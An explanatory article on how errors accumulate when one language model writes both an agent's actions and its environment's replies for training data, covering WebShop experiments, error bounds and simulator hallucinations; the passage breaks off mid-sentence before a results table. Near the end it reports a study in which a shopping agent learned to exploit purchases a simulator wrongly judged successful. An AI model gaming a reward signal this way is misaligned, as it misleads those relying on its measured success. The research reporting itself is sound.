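# Drift in training data when one language model simulates both the agent and its environment

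## How a language model can play both agent and environment

A language-model agent is a language model that works through a task by taking actions, such as typing a search or pressing a button, and reading the result of each before choosing the next. To train one, developers need records of whole interactions. They can collect these by running a model on a real website, tool or game. They can also have one language model write the whole record, alternating between choosing an action and writing the reply the website might have given, until the task ends. These written replies can differ from what the real website would have returned. Each reply builds on the earlier ones, so the gap tends to widen, and this widening is called drift.

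### One shopping trip

For *WebShop*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) built an imitation online shop from 1.18 million products scraped from amazon.com and collected 12,087 shopping instructions from crowd workers. The shop has a search page, results pages, product pages and pages of further product details. The agent types a query on the search page. On every other page it can only click buttons, and clicking Buy ends the episode.

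One instruction asks for men's loungewear with long sleeves and an elastic waistband, for daily wear, in the colour "multi 7" and size x-large, for under 80 dollars. In an episode that Li, Wang and colleagues reproduce in *From Word to World* (2025), the agent searches for "mens sleep lounge long sleeve elastic waistband multi 7 x-large under 80". The shop returns 50 results, with a pyjama set at $43.59 on top. The agent clicks on the set, then on the size, then on the colour, and buys it with its seventh action. WebShop computes the score automatically:

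$$\text{score} = k \cdot \frac{\text{attributes matched} + \text{options matched} + c}{\text{attributes requested} + \text{options requested} + 1}$$

Attributes are properties such as long sleeves, and options are choices such as size. The term $c$ is 1 if the price is within the limit and 0 if not. The factor $k$ lowers the score when the product is the wrong kind. If the attributes here are long sleeves, elastic waistband and daily wear, there are six possible points, and the right pyjamas in the wrong colour score 5/6. Only a score of 1 counts as success.

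The *agent* in this episode is the model that chooses the searches and clicks. The *environment* is the shop, and the text of each page it returns is an *observation*. An action and the observation that follows it make one *turn*, and the record of all the turns in the episode is a *trajectory*.

An agent cannot choose well from the latest page alone. The product page reads much the same before and after the click on x-large, so only the earlier turns show whether the agent has picked a size. For this reason Verma, Tec and colleagues (2026), in *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning*, define the state as the whole history:

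$$s_{t+1} = [s_t;\ a_t;\ o_t]$$

The semicolons denote concatenation, so the new state is the old one followed by the latest action $a_t$ and observation $o_t$. Because nothing is removed, a wrong observation at turn two is still in the state at turn seven.

### Why one model can fill both roles

The agent's *policy*, written $\pi$, gives the probability of each possible action after a given history. The environment has a corresponding rule $P$ for observations. The probability of a whole trajectory $\tau$, from a given starting state, is the product of the two over all turns:

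$$p(\tau) = \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\; P(o_t \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Each factor is the probability of the next stretch of text, given the text before it. Language models learn such probabilities when they train to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) concludes that training on interaction records can teach one model both to choose actions and to predict their results. The two tasks don't need separate training objectives.

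The prompt determines which role the model plays. Verma and colleagues use one prompt to have their model produce a single action as a WebShop customer, and another to have it produce the next page as the shop. The prompts can also contain different information. In Twenty Questions, the answerer's prompt must include the name of the hidden object, and the guesser's prompt must omit it.

The two roles are not fully symmetric, though. A model can predict a customer's next click fairly well from the instruction and the page, but the shop's next page depends on a catalogue of over a million products that is not in the history. WebShop's search engine is deterministic, so each query has one correct results page, and a model without the catalogue can only write a likely one. The shop prompt of Verma and colleagues asks for three listings after a search and requires the target product to be among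 them, which the real search engine does not guarantee. This makes the simulated shop easier for the agent, at least at the search step.

### What developers do with trajectories

In **supervised fine-tuning**, a developer trains the model to reproduce the actions in a trajectory, predicting each token from the history before it. *LMRL Gym* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2023) uses the older name, behavioural cloning. The training target usually leaves out the observations, so the model does not practise writing shop pages, but it does learn to act on them. If a page is false, the model learns which click suits a page that does not exist. Without filtering, this method also copies bad actions as readily as good ones. A common remedy is to keep only the successful episodes, but this depends on judging success correctly.

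**Offline reinforcement learning** also works from a fixed store of trajectories, but uses their rewards to learn which actions were worth taking. The simplest method in this literature is Monte Carlo return. For each action, the developer adds up the rewards from that point on, $G_t = \sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t} r_k$, where $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. A small added component $Q$ then learns to predict that sum from the history and the action by minimising the squared error $(Q(s_t,a_t) - G_t)^2$. When the agent acts, it favours actions with a high predicted value, in proportion to $\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of that preference. Failed episodes are useful because the agent can still learn from a good search that came before a bad purchase. In simulated trajectories, the rewards can be wrong as well as the pages.

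In **online reinforcement learning**, the agent generates its training data as it learns, rather than drawing on a fixed store. It attempts a task, receives a reward, and tries again with a slightly updated policy. In GRPO, a widely used method, the agent attempts the same task several times, and the developer scores each attempt as $(r_i - \mu)/\sigma$, its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely. Something has to respond to the agent live at every turn of every attempt.

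### Why simulate at all

Providing those live answers takes a lot of engineering. Li, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, point out that each new environment requires its own tool interfaces, setup and reward functions, which makes it impractical to cover a broad range of environments. They instead prompt a language model to simulate the environment, giving it the tool descriptions, the reply formats and an example trajectory. This requires no access to the actual system or its data, which matters when somebody else owns the system. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, add that real environments raise safety and privacy concerns, and that nobody can reset the real world to an earlier state and try again. For example, an agent cannot undo a checkout in WebShop,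 and after a purchase from an actual shop somebody would have to return the goods.

Speed and cost are less clear reasons to use simulation, because a language model that answers every turn is slow and costs money, while WebShop is an ordinary program that developers can run themselves. WebShop therefore doesn't illustrate the need for simulation well, but it is useful for testing simulation because the correct response is always available. WebShop is also an imitation of Amazon, so researchers who refer to the "real" environment in these experiments mostly mean the benchmark's own program.

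### Who writes and who learns

Papers use the description "a language model simulating its environment" for several quite different set-ups. They differ in which model generates the training data and which model is trained on it.

| Arrangement | Writes the actions | Writes the observations | Model in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-training | Model A | Model A | Model A |
| Teacher-written data | Strong model B | Strong model B | Model A |
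| Separate simulator | Model A | Model B | Model A |

Verma and colleagues use self-training. GPT-2 writes both sides of the dialogue games and then trains on the result, and Llama-3-8B does the same in WebShop. They chose this because, if a stronger model had written the data, it would be unclear whether an improvement came from their method or from that model.

When a stronger model writes the training data, a gain in the smaller model is weak evidence that a model can usefully simulate an environment for itself. Li and colleagues had GPT-5 and o4-mini write entire trajectories, including the customer's lines, and fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models on them. On the customer-service benchmark tau2-bench, GPT-5 averages 67.6%, while Qwen3-8B averages 23.8% before this fine-tuning. The small model could therefore improve a good deal just by copying a better agent's actions, however poor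 the invented observations were.

With a separate simulator, the agent chooses its own actions and another model generates the environment's responses. A second experiment in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* works this way. In it, o4-mini responds to the agent during reinforcement learning and judges at the end whether the agent has succeeded. The literature often calls such a simulator a world model. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a text world model as a function that takes a state and a candidate action and returns a text description of the next state. Some simulators are specially trained. For *From Word to World*, Li and colleagues fine-tuned 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on tens of thousands of recorded interactions per environment. The accuracy of these fine-tuned models does not indicate what an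 ordinary model will produce when prompted to simulate a shop.

### Coherence and fidelity

A trajectory is *coherent* if its text is internally consistent. For example, the product that the agent clicks was on the results page, and its price stays the same until checkout. A trajectory has *fidelity* if its observations match what the real environment would have returned for the same actions. A reader can check coherence from the text alone but needs the real environment to check fidelity.

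*From Word to World* gives an example of a simulated reply that is internally consistent but inaccurate. When asked for the SWIFT codes of banks in Japan, a real banking service returns a long list, with entries such as FCTOJPJ1XXX for ABN AMRO Clearing Tokyo. The simulator returns the correct fields and country, but it lists four banks whose codes are useless strings of digits like 12345678.

Common sense can also mislead a simulator. In the household game ALFWorld, an agent at a bed with two pillows enters "pick up pillow 1". The game replies that nothing happens, because the command it accepts is "take pillow 1 from bed 1". A simulator that relied on plausibility would let the agent pick up the pillow. The resulting text would be coherent, but it would teach the agent a command that does not work. The fine-tuned simulator, which was trained on 40,000 recorded ALFWorld trajectories, correctly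 replied to a similar wrong command that nothing happens.

A simulator can reproduce an environment faithfully in different words. For example, when an agent examines a door in the text game TextWorld, the game describes it as "a wooden door" and the simulator's description is that it "looks well-built", but the door is locked in both.

Verma and colleagues argue that having one model in both roles keeps trajectories "internally coherent". The claim is only about coherence, and their own examples show that even coherence can fail. In one simulated shopping run, the agent clicks on a product number that was not in the search results, and the shop opens a page for an unrelated polo shirt instead of rejecting the click. In their example of a good run, the agent orders a green T-shirt in size 3x-large and earns full marks, but the summary of its key steps includes a click on the size and none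 on the colour. The text doesn't show whether the summary skips a step or the run got full marks for a purchase that WebShop might have scored lower.

### The benchmarks

Most of the experiments on drift and simulated training data use one or more of these:

- **WebShop**: find and buy a product that fits a written instruction.
- **TextWorld**: explore rooms, collect objects and unlock doors in automatically generated text adventures.
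- **ALFWorld**: do household chores by text command, such as cooling a mug and putting it in the coffee machine. Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *ALFWorld*, built it on the TextWorld engine.
- **SciWorld**: carry out simple science experiments in a text world, such as measuring the melting point of tin.
- **Twenty Questions**: identify a hidden object by asking yes-or-no questions.
- **Car Dealer**: negotiate the sale of a car with a buyer who has a budget and a preferred brand.
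- **tau2-bench**: help airline or retail customers over several turns, using the company's software tools.
- **OfficeBench**: complete office work that runs across several applications.

In Twenty Questions and Car Dealer, the "real" environment is also a language model. For Twenty Questions, Abdulhai and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write 1,000 conversations and fine-tuned two small GPT-2 models on them, one to guess and one to answer. These two models then generated the benchmark's 100,000 conversations by talking to each other. Abdulhai and colleagues built Car Dealer in a similar way. They warn that such models may respond very differently from people, and they intended the tasks for comparing training algorithms. Fidelity in these two games therefore means agreement with another language model, and an agent that sells more cars has become better at selling to that model.

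## Generating trajectories with one model in both roles

Verma and colleagues generated self-simulated data for BOOST, a method that learns how much to weight each training trajectory. They began with recorded trajectories, which they call real, and had the model write one simulated counterpart for each. For WebShop, they recorded 2,000 shopping trips with GPT-4. For the two dialogue games, they used existing conversations from LMRL Gym, 40,000 for Twenty Questions and 4,400 for Car Dealer.

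### One turn at a time

The procedure for a single trajectory has four steps:

1. Copy the first observation and the first action from a recorded trajectory. In WebShop, this real prefix consists of the page with the shopping instruction and the agent's opening search.
2. Prompt the model as the environment, and have it write the next observation.
3. Prompt the same model as the agent, and have it write the next action.
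4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the agent takes a final action, such as clicking Buy Now, naming the hidden object or agreeing on a price, or until the trajectory reaches its maximum length.

Every prompt contains the role's rules, an example of a valid trajectory and the full history so far. Verma and colleagues list the agent's action before the observation in each cycle, but the copied prefix already ends with an action, so the environment's observation has to come next.

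The model generates most of each trajectory itself. In a shopping trip with four actions (search, open a product, pick a size, buy), GPT-4 wrote the search, and the model wrote the other three actions and every page after the opening one. In a full game of Twenty Questions, the model writes nineteen of the questions and all of the answers. Verma and colleagues did not vary the length of the copied prefix, so it is unclear whether copying five turns would give better data than copying one action.

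Each record gets one simulated counterpart, so the simulated data doubles the training set. The smallest WebShop experiments, which use 30% of the training data, have roughly 360 recorded trips and as many simulated ones, if the product categories are about equal in size. The prefixes come only from categories that the model trains on, so the simulated data contains no tasks from the test categories.

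### What the environment prompts contain

In Twenty Questions, the model playing the answerer must reply truthfully with exactly "Yes." or "No." The format is easy to follow, but answering truthfully may be harder for the model used, GPT-2, which dates from 2019, has 117 million parameters and was not trained to follow instructions. Verma and colleagues do not report how often its answers are true. A wrong "No" to "Is it alive?" would look normal in the transcript, and the agent would spend its remaining questions on inanimate objects.

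The prompt tells the simulated car buyer to counter any price above a target, accept any price at or below it, and walk away after a fixed number of failed rounds. A seller trained on buyers who obey this prompt gets no practice with people who hesitate over a fair offer.

The WebShop prompt has four rules:

- After a search, return three products with their codes, names and prices, and include the target product.
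- After a click on a product code, return that product's page, with real option values for the target.
- After a click on an option, confirm the click.
- After a click on the back button, return the latest search results.

Under the first rule, an agent that clicks at random on one of the three results has a one-in-three chance of opening the target. In the real WebShop, each search returns 50 products on five pages. When Yao and colleagues used the instruction as the query, the target was among the first ten results nearly a third of the time and missing from all 50 more than half the time. A random click on the first page would therefore find the target about 3% of the time.

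That comparison overstates the difference in difficulty, because WebShop gives full marks for any product that meets the request. Yao and colleagues also tested a program that had access to the hidden scoring and could try every option of every product in the results. It got full marks on 85.4% of tasks when it used the instruction as its query. So the 50 results usually include a suitable product, and the main difficulty is picking it out. The simulated shop removes most of that difficulty by offering only three products, one of which is right by design.

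The agent's prompt further narrows the task by allowing only one search. WebShop has no such limit, and human experts searched more than once in about a quarter of their trips. One expert wanted blackout shades 66 inches wide and high. After looking at a product from the first search, the expert searched again for "66 x 66 blackout shades" and earned full marks with a product from the new results. An agent that learns from one-search trajectories has no examples of this kind of recovery.

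The four rules also leave gaps. They do not cover a click on a product that is not on the page, and the model confirms a click on an option whether or not the product has that option. They do not cover the purchase either, and Verma and colleagues do not explain how a simulated purchase gets its score.

### A whole trajectory in one call

In Simia-SFT, the pipeline behind the teacher-written data in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, GPT-5 or o4-mini instead writes the complete trajectory in a single response, from the user's first request to the last tool result.

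The pipeline starts from seed trajectories, which serve as examples and do not become part of the output. A language model first screens the seeds. It rejects those with an unfinished task, inconsistent reasoning or a faulty format. The writing model then receives one seed, the descriptions of the available tools, the policy rules and the required format. Its instructions are to invent a completely new task that needs similar problem-solving, in about as many turns as the seed. By running this many times at a temperature of 1.0, a setting that makes the output more varied, Li and colleagues turn a small number of seeds into a large dataset:

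| Benchmark | Seed trajectories | Simulated trajectories | Simulated per seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench | about 5,000 | 90,000 | 18 |
| WebShop, Mind2Web (web browsing) and an operating-system task | 668 | 15,000 | 22 |
| OfficeBench | 76 | 30,000 | 395 |

Each OfficeBench seed task uses a single application, while the simulated tasks span several. The model has no recorded example of these combinations to imitate, so it must infer from the tool descriptions how the applications would respond. Li and colleagues therefore added practical advice to the prompt. For example, the agent should list a folder's contents before opening a file, because wrong paths are a common error.

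The seeds for tau2-bench are also at least partly simulated. They come from a dataset called APIGen-MT, and the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, by a different team of Li and colleagues, lists that dataset's trajectories under "model simulation".

After generation, Simia-SFT uses a program with fixed rules to repair broken JSON (the structured text format of the tool calls), for instance by adding a missing bracket. The program discards trajectories that it cannot parse or that call a tool outside the list. These checks ensure that each call has a valid form, but not that its result is right.

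Li and colleagues give an example of such a result. An agent asks an airline's system for the details of a customer, nina_cho_7712. The reference trajectory contains no such lookup, so the simulator reasons that it can fill the fields with "plausible data". It makes up a birth date, a credit card, an address at 123 Main St in New York and a "regular" membership. The output is valid JSON with sensible values, so it would pass a format check. A "gold" membership would also pass, but it would change what the agent should do next if the airline gives gold members free bags.

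Even when the customer is fictional and has no true membership level, the simulator can still misrepresent how the real system behaves. The simulated airline might accept a cancellation that the real one would refuse, or return a field that the real tool does not have. No rule in the pipeline tests for these errors. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limit, describing their data as "bounded by the synthesizer's semantic correctness", and warn that simulation may introduce biases that differ from real deployments.

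Writing everything in one call creates another problem, because the model writing the agent's lines also knows what the user wants and what the tools will return. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024) studied this in social role-play in *Is this the real life?*, using GPT-3.5 and the open model Mixtral-8x7B. They had a single model write whole dialogues with full knowledge of both characters. They also had two copies of a model play one character each, without seeing the other's private goals. GPT-4 rated the single model's characters significantly higher at achieving their goals, and human judges found those dialogues more natural. In bargaining scenes, the single model's characters always reached a deal, while the separate copies tended to leave when agreement looked unlikely.

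Shared information explains only part of this. Zhou and colleagues also let separate players see each other's goals. These players did about as well as the single writer's characters at finding a mutual friend, but still did significantly worse at bargaining. The single writer seems to steer both sides towards agreement. The study used old models and scenes between people rather than tool use, but a trajectory generated in one call carries the same risk. The agent may ask the right question because the model writing both sides has already fixed the answer. BOOST's separate prompts reduce this risk, as long as the target stays out of the agent's prompt.

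Both methods give up realism to save money. *Understanding by Reconstruction* (2026) warns of "extensive hallucinations" both when an agent acts in a simulated environment and when a model writes the whole trajectory. Its own method also has a model invent tool calls and their results, but requires every trajectory to end in a real software repository. BOOST instead fixes the beginning of the trajectory.

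### Why the early turns might be sound

Verma and colleagues expect their procedure to produce usable trajectories for two reasons. First, one model plays both roles, so the observations it generates are consistent with its "own internal world model". Second, the real prefix keeps the early turns grounded. They conclude that "distributional drift accumulates only in later turns", where BOOST can learn to discount poor continuations.

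A model can be consistent with itself and still be wrong, which weakens the argument from a shared world model. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) tested what a model learns from simulating its own actions in ALFWorld. Before each choice, the model predicted what the game would show after each of four candidate actions, then scored the candidates with those predictions available. The experiments concern planning rather than training data, but one model plays every role, as in BOOST.

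Their smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, is a close relative of the Llama-3-8B that simulated WebShop for Verma and colleagues. It described 86% of failed actions as if they had worked, even though its prompt included the game's failure message, "Nothing happens." In one case, the agent was already at a garbage can and considered going to it. The model predicted that the agent would arrive and find the CD it was looking for, but in the real game this move does nothing. The prediction raised the model's score for the move above its score for the best one.

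Two larger models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters, recognised more failures, but mostly for actions they had already rated worst. Giving each of the three models its own predictions changed its choice accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points, while giving it the true observations raised accuracy by 8 to 11 points. Chen and Chen conclude that self-simulation mostly restates the model's existing judgements.

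This kind of agreement could be harmful in training data. If the model in the agent's role wrongly expects a command to work, the same model in the environment's role will often write that it worked. The transcript contains no contradiction for a reader or a filter to find. A different simulator may not share the mistake. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose by 5 points when Chen and Chen gave it the 27-billion-parameter model's predictions instead of its own.

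The real prefix cannot drift because it is copied, but that gives little reason to expect the text after it not to drift. The prefix fixes the task and the first action, and the model then invents the environment's first reply. In WebShop, that reply is the list of search results, which determines which products the agent can choose.

Verma and colleagues justify their design by saying that drift stays small until later turns, but they report no experiment that tests this. They did calculate how far simulated trajectories lie from the nearest real ones, using the model's internal representation of the text. That calculation gives one number for a whole trajectory, so it cannot show when in the episode the two diverge.

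### Two simulated shopping trips

The order for the green T-shirt and the click on an unlisted product come from two WebShop trajectories that Verma and colleagues summarise. BOOST raised the weight of the T-shirt trajectory by 5.2% and lowered the weight of the other by 2.8%.

The T-shirt must be for men, with long sleeves, in size "3x-large big" and under $70. The agent searches for these features and gets a list of long-sleeved T-shirts. It clicks on one, and the page lists the right size and colour at $49.99. The agent selects the size, buys the shirt and receives a reward of 1.

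Each page follows sensibly from the action before it, but Verma and colleagues do not report trying the same actions in WebShop. Its search engine might not have listed that shirt. The agent also never clicked on green, which might have lowered the score because WebShop counts only the options that the agent has selected. The search query suggests that the instruction asked for two attributes, machine washing and long sleeves. If so, the shirt would score 4/5, and the trip would count as a failure.

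The worse trajectory begins with a request for a men's dress shirt in kelly green, size 2T, for under $50. The agent starts with a reasonable search, "mens dress shirts kelly green 2t". The results page then lists three product codes, B0969G2DH8, B07F9K8K3R and B07R9T8K3R. A real results page would have ten products, so the model almost certainly generated this one. The last two codes differ in only two of their ten characters, which suggests that the model made up at least one of them.

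The agent then clicks on B09QQP3356, the unlisted product. The real WebShop would have no such button, but the model has been prompted to simulate a product page after a click on a product code, so it writes one for a short-sleeved polo shirt in the wrong colours and without the requested size. The model contributed to the error in both roles, by inventing the product as the agent and making it available to buy as the shop.

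The agent writes that it has no valid action, later tries a second search, moves between unrelated products and then buys something that does not fit the request, earning a reward of 0. Verma and colleagues count the second search as a violation of the environment's rules, but the one-search limit comes from their own prompt. In the real shop, going back to search again would have been a good way to recover.

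The size is also hard to simulate. In the United States, 2T is a toddler size, so a men's shirt in 2T sounds like a mistake. But WebShop's instruction writers choose options from an existing product, so the catalogue should contain a shirt that offers both. A model that relies on what shops usually sell would be unlikely to invent such a shirt.

Verma and colleagues trace the failure to an "early hallucination". The first action the model wrote was the click on the unlisted product, immediately after the first page it wrote. One example cannot show how common this is, but here the trajectory stopped following the real shop's rules as soon as the copied text ended.

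## Why errors accumulate from turn to turn

Verma and colleagues expect drift to appear mainly in the later turns of a simulated trajectory. Part of this follows from probability alone. Even if a simulator is equally accurate at every turn, its trajectories move further from the real ones as they get longer. Only experiments can show whether the simulator also becomes less accurate in later turns.

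### Adding up the divergence

Suppose the same agent acts in a real environment and in a simulated one, from the same starting point. The real environment produces observations with probabilities $P$, and the simulator produces them with probabilities $\hat P$. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the agent's choices and the environment's replies, so the ratio of its probabilities in the two worlds is

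$$\frac{\hat p(\tau)}{p(\tau)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,\hat P(o_t \mid s_t, a_t)}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(o_t \mid s_t, a_t)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\hat P(o_t \mid s_t, a_t)}{P(o_t \mid s_t, a_t)}$$

Given the same history, the agent is equally likely to take any particular action in either world, so the agent's terms cancel and only the simulator's errors remain.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

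$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat p \,\|\, p) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{\hat p}\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t) \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)\big) \Big]$$

Each term is the simulator's divergence at one turn, averaged over the histories that occur in simulated episodes. No term can be negative, so the total never falls as an episode gets longer. If every term equals $\varepsilon$, the total after $T$ turns is $T\varepsilon$.

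A real prefix removes the error terms for the copied turns and leaves the others unchanged. In BOOST, the prefix doesn't include the first page of search results, so that page's error counts in full. In WebShop, it may be the largest term, because the model has to write a whole list of products, whereas the page hardly changes after a click on a size.

The cancellation requires the same agent in both environments. GPT-4 produced the recorded WebShop trajectories that Verma and colleagues used, but Llama-3-8B wrote most of the actions in the simulated ones. Any distance between the two sets therefore reflects both drift and the difference between the two agents.

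The order of the two distributions also matters. WebShop is deterministic, so $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat p \,\|\, p)$ is infinite if the simulator gives even a tiny probability to a page the shop would never return. It is also unclear what the "real" next page would be after an invented one, since the shop could never have produced that history. Using $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, \hat p)$ instead avoids both problems. It averages over real histories, and in a deterministic environment each term is $-\ln$ of the probability that the simulator gives to the correct observation.

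### What a 2% error rate does

Suppose a simulator gives the correct observation with probability 98% at every turn, and any other observation makes the rest of the trajectory useless. Each turn adds $-\ln 0.98$, or about 0.020, to the divergence. After ten turns the divergence is 0.20, and the chance that a trajectory has no errors is $0.98^{10}$, or 82%. That chance falls to 55% after 30 turns and to just under half after 35.

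| Chance of a fatal error per turn | Spoiled by turn 10 | Spoiled by turn 20 | Spoiled by turn 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 26% |
| 2% | 18% | 33% | 45% |
| 5% | 40% | 64% | 79% |

Simulators can be very accurate in favourable conditions. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey by Li and colleagues, puts the one-step accuracy of fine-tuned simulators at about 99% in ALFWorld and SciWorld. At that rate, if every error were fatal, about a quarter of 30-turn trajectories would be useless. Many errors are probably not fatal, but an ordinary prompted model is likely to make more.

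The table uses the same risk of error for every turn, but the risk probably varies in practice. The model is much more likely to make an error when it writes a simulated shop's search results than when it confirms a click. For WebShop, the number of searches may therefore predict drift better than the number of turns.

### Errors that lead to more errors

The figures in the table are the same whether or not the simulator gets worse after a mistake, because the first error always follows a history with no errors. A rising error rate affects only the turns after that. If the rate is 2% per turn until the first error and 20% from then on, the share of trajectories with at least one error by turn 30 is still 45%. But the average number of wrong observations per trajectory is 1.9, compared with 0.6 at a constant 2%, and the trajectories with any errors contain about four each.

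*Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2016) shows how errors can accumulate in a simple video game called Shooter. The player moves a spaceship along the bottom of the screen and fires at three targets, each with a bullseye that slides back and forth. The simulator predicts every pixel of the next image from the current image alone. It can predict everything except the bullseyes, because one image doesn't always show which way they are moving.

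Though it looks minor, this flaw leads to larger errors when the simulator runs on its own output, even though no simulator of this kind can have a lower one-step error. A misplaced bullseye creates an image unlike any in the training data. The simulator makes worse predictions from that image, which makes the next one stranger still. After a few steps, the targets themselves tend to disappear. Talvitie also presents a simulator that makes the same errors on real images but gives sensible predictions from damaged ones. One-step accuracy alone is therefore not enough to tell whether errors will spread.

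Shooter is only a loose analogy for a simulated shop. A page for a shirt that does not exist looks much like any other product page, so it probably resembles pages in the language model's training data. The greater danger is that the model treats the page as true. Once the search results list an invented shirt, the model also has to invent its sizes, colours and price, which may all be plausible but cannot be correct because there is no real shirt for them to match.

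### Lost reward and the square of the length

A wrong observation can reduce the agent's reward at every later turn. Longer episodes have more turns where an error can occur, and each error can affect more later turns, so the lost reward can grow with the square of the episode's length.

Talvitie states this as a bound, adapted from Ross and Bagnell's *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012). The bound compares the total reward that a fixed policy earns over $T$ turns in the real environment with the total that the simulator predicts for it. If the reward at each turn lies between 0 and $M$, the average gap is at most

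$$\frac{M}{1-\gamma} \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} (\gamma^t - \gamma^T)\, \varepsilon_t$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. The error $\varepsilon_t$ is the sum of the absolute differences between the real and simulated probabilities at turn $t$, averaged over real histories. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the weight on $\varepsilon_t$ approaches $M(T-t)$, which is the most reward the agent could lose in the turns that remain. With a constant error $\varepsilon$, the bound becomes

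$$M\,\varepsilon\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}$$

The bound is $45M\varepsilon$ for 10 turns and $435M\varepsilon$ for 30, so tripling the number of turns makes it nearly ten times as large.

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, derive this quadratic growth in two steps. They use total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the two worlds differ by at most $\delta$ at each turn, the distributions of their states after $t$ turns differ by at most $t\delta$. (The lemma is stated for KL divergence, but its proof and bound are for total variation.) The bound on the reward gap at each turn then also grows in proportion to $t$, so the bound on the total gap grows with the square of the number of turns.

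Their full bound also covers the case where the agent's policy has changed since it collected the data that trained the simulator:

$$\eta \;\ge\; \hat\eta - \left[\frac{2\gamma\, r_{\max}(\varepsilon_m + 2\varepsilon_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{4\, r_{\max}\,\varepsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}\right]$$

The real return is $\eta$, the return in the simulator is $\hat\eta$, and $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward at any turn. The simulator's error is $\varepsilon_m$ and the change in policy is $\varepsilon_\pi$, both measured in total variation. Episodes have no fixed end, so the effective length is $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10 turns when $\gamma$ is 0.9. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) has the same squared term for the simulator's error.

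The bound soon becomes too loose to use. With a simulator error of 0.02, an unchanged policy and rewards between 0 and 1, it allows a gap of 3.6 at $\gamma = 0.9$, where the largest possible return is 10. At $\gamma = 0.97$, it allows a gap of 43, although the largest possible return is only about 33. Janner and colleagues call this kind of analysis "overly pessimistic". Someone who took their bounds literally would not use the simulator at all. Yet in their experiments with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the learned simulator was accurate enough for runs of 200 steps, although not for 500.

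Both versions of the bound also assume that reward can arrive at every turn. WebShop gives a single score at the end, so an error can cost at most that one score, however early it occurs. At a 2% error rate, the success rates in the simulated and real shops could differ by at most 18 percentage points over ten turns, and this limit grows no faster than the number of turns. A bound that grows with the square of the number of turns suits the set-up in Verma and colleagues' theoretical analysis, where the agent loses one point for every turn before it completes the task.

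These results concern how wrong the simulator's estimate of a policy's reward can be. This error directly affects training on Monte Carlo returns, which are computed from the recorded rewards. It affects supervised fine-tuning less directly, because an inflated score does no harm if the episode's actions would also have worked in the real environment.

### When the simulator is the agent's own model

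The derivation holds for any simulator, but using the agent's own model can make the terms larger. Each term is an average over the actions the agent chooses. Suppose a household game offers 50 commands and the simulator is wrong about one of them, treating it as working when it doesn't. An agent that chose at random would trigger the error on 2% of turns. But if the agent's model makes the same mistake, the agent may choose that command far more often. If it does so on one turn in five, the error rate is 20%, even though the simulator still handles 49 of the 50 commands correctly.

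For training data, this is only a hypothesis. The planning experiments by Chen and Chen fit it, because Llama-3.1-8B described most failed actions in ALFWorld as if they had worked. A direct test would have the same agent generate trajectories in two simulated environments, one run by its own model and the other by a different but equally accurate model, and compare the errors.

There is better evidence that an agent can come to rely on moves a simulator wrongly accepts, although in this case the simulator was a separate model from the agent. In *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?*, Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen2.5-7B shopping agent inside a simulated WebShop. The simulator was another Qwen2.5-7B model, further trained to predict the shop's pages and judge whether each purchase succeeded. The researchers then replayed the agent's actions in the real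 WebShop program. After 30 training updates, 37 of 1,024 episodes were false successes, meaning that the simulator accepted a purchase that failed in the real shop. After 75 updates, there were 131. The number of episodes in which the simulator rejected a purchase that worked in the real shop stayed between 8 and 12.

The agent was probably learning which purchases the simulator would wrongly accept, because training rewarded it for those purchases. This does not require the agent and simulator to share beliefs, and it would not happen in the same way when a model writes a fixed set of trajectories without learning from them as it goes. Whether a simulator produces more false successes or false failures depends on the environment. In replayed ALFWorld episodes, Mao and colleagues found 97 false failures and 45 false successes.

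Self-simulation also removes a source of correction. In the real ALFWorld, an agent that gets the reply "Nothing happens" can try something else. In self-simulated data, everything after the real prefix comes from the model, its prompt or chance, so no new fact about the real game can enter.

### Models that slip into each other's role

A model that plays both sides of an interaction may also confuse them. Luo and Laban (2026) studied this in *SPASM*, using conversations between a responder and a client with a problem and an assigned personality. They used all nine pairings of GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus, including each model with itself.

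Researchers looked for "echoing", in which a speaker abandons its own role and takes on its partner's. In one conversation, the client says that investment and savings options are confusing and asks how to simplify them. The responder suggests starting with basic goals. The client then asks, "Have you thought about creating a budget first?", as if the responder needed help. By turn 13, the client is offering emotional support.

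Human annotators read a sample of 50 conversations from each pairing and found echoing at these rates:

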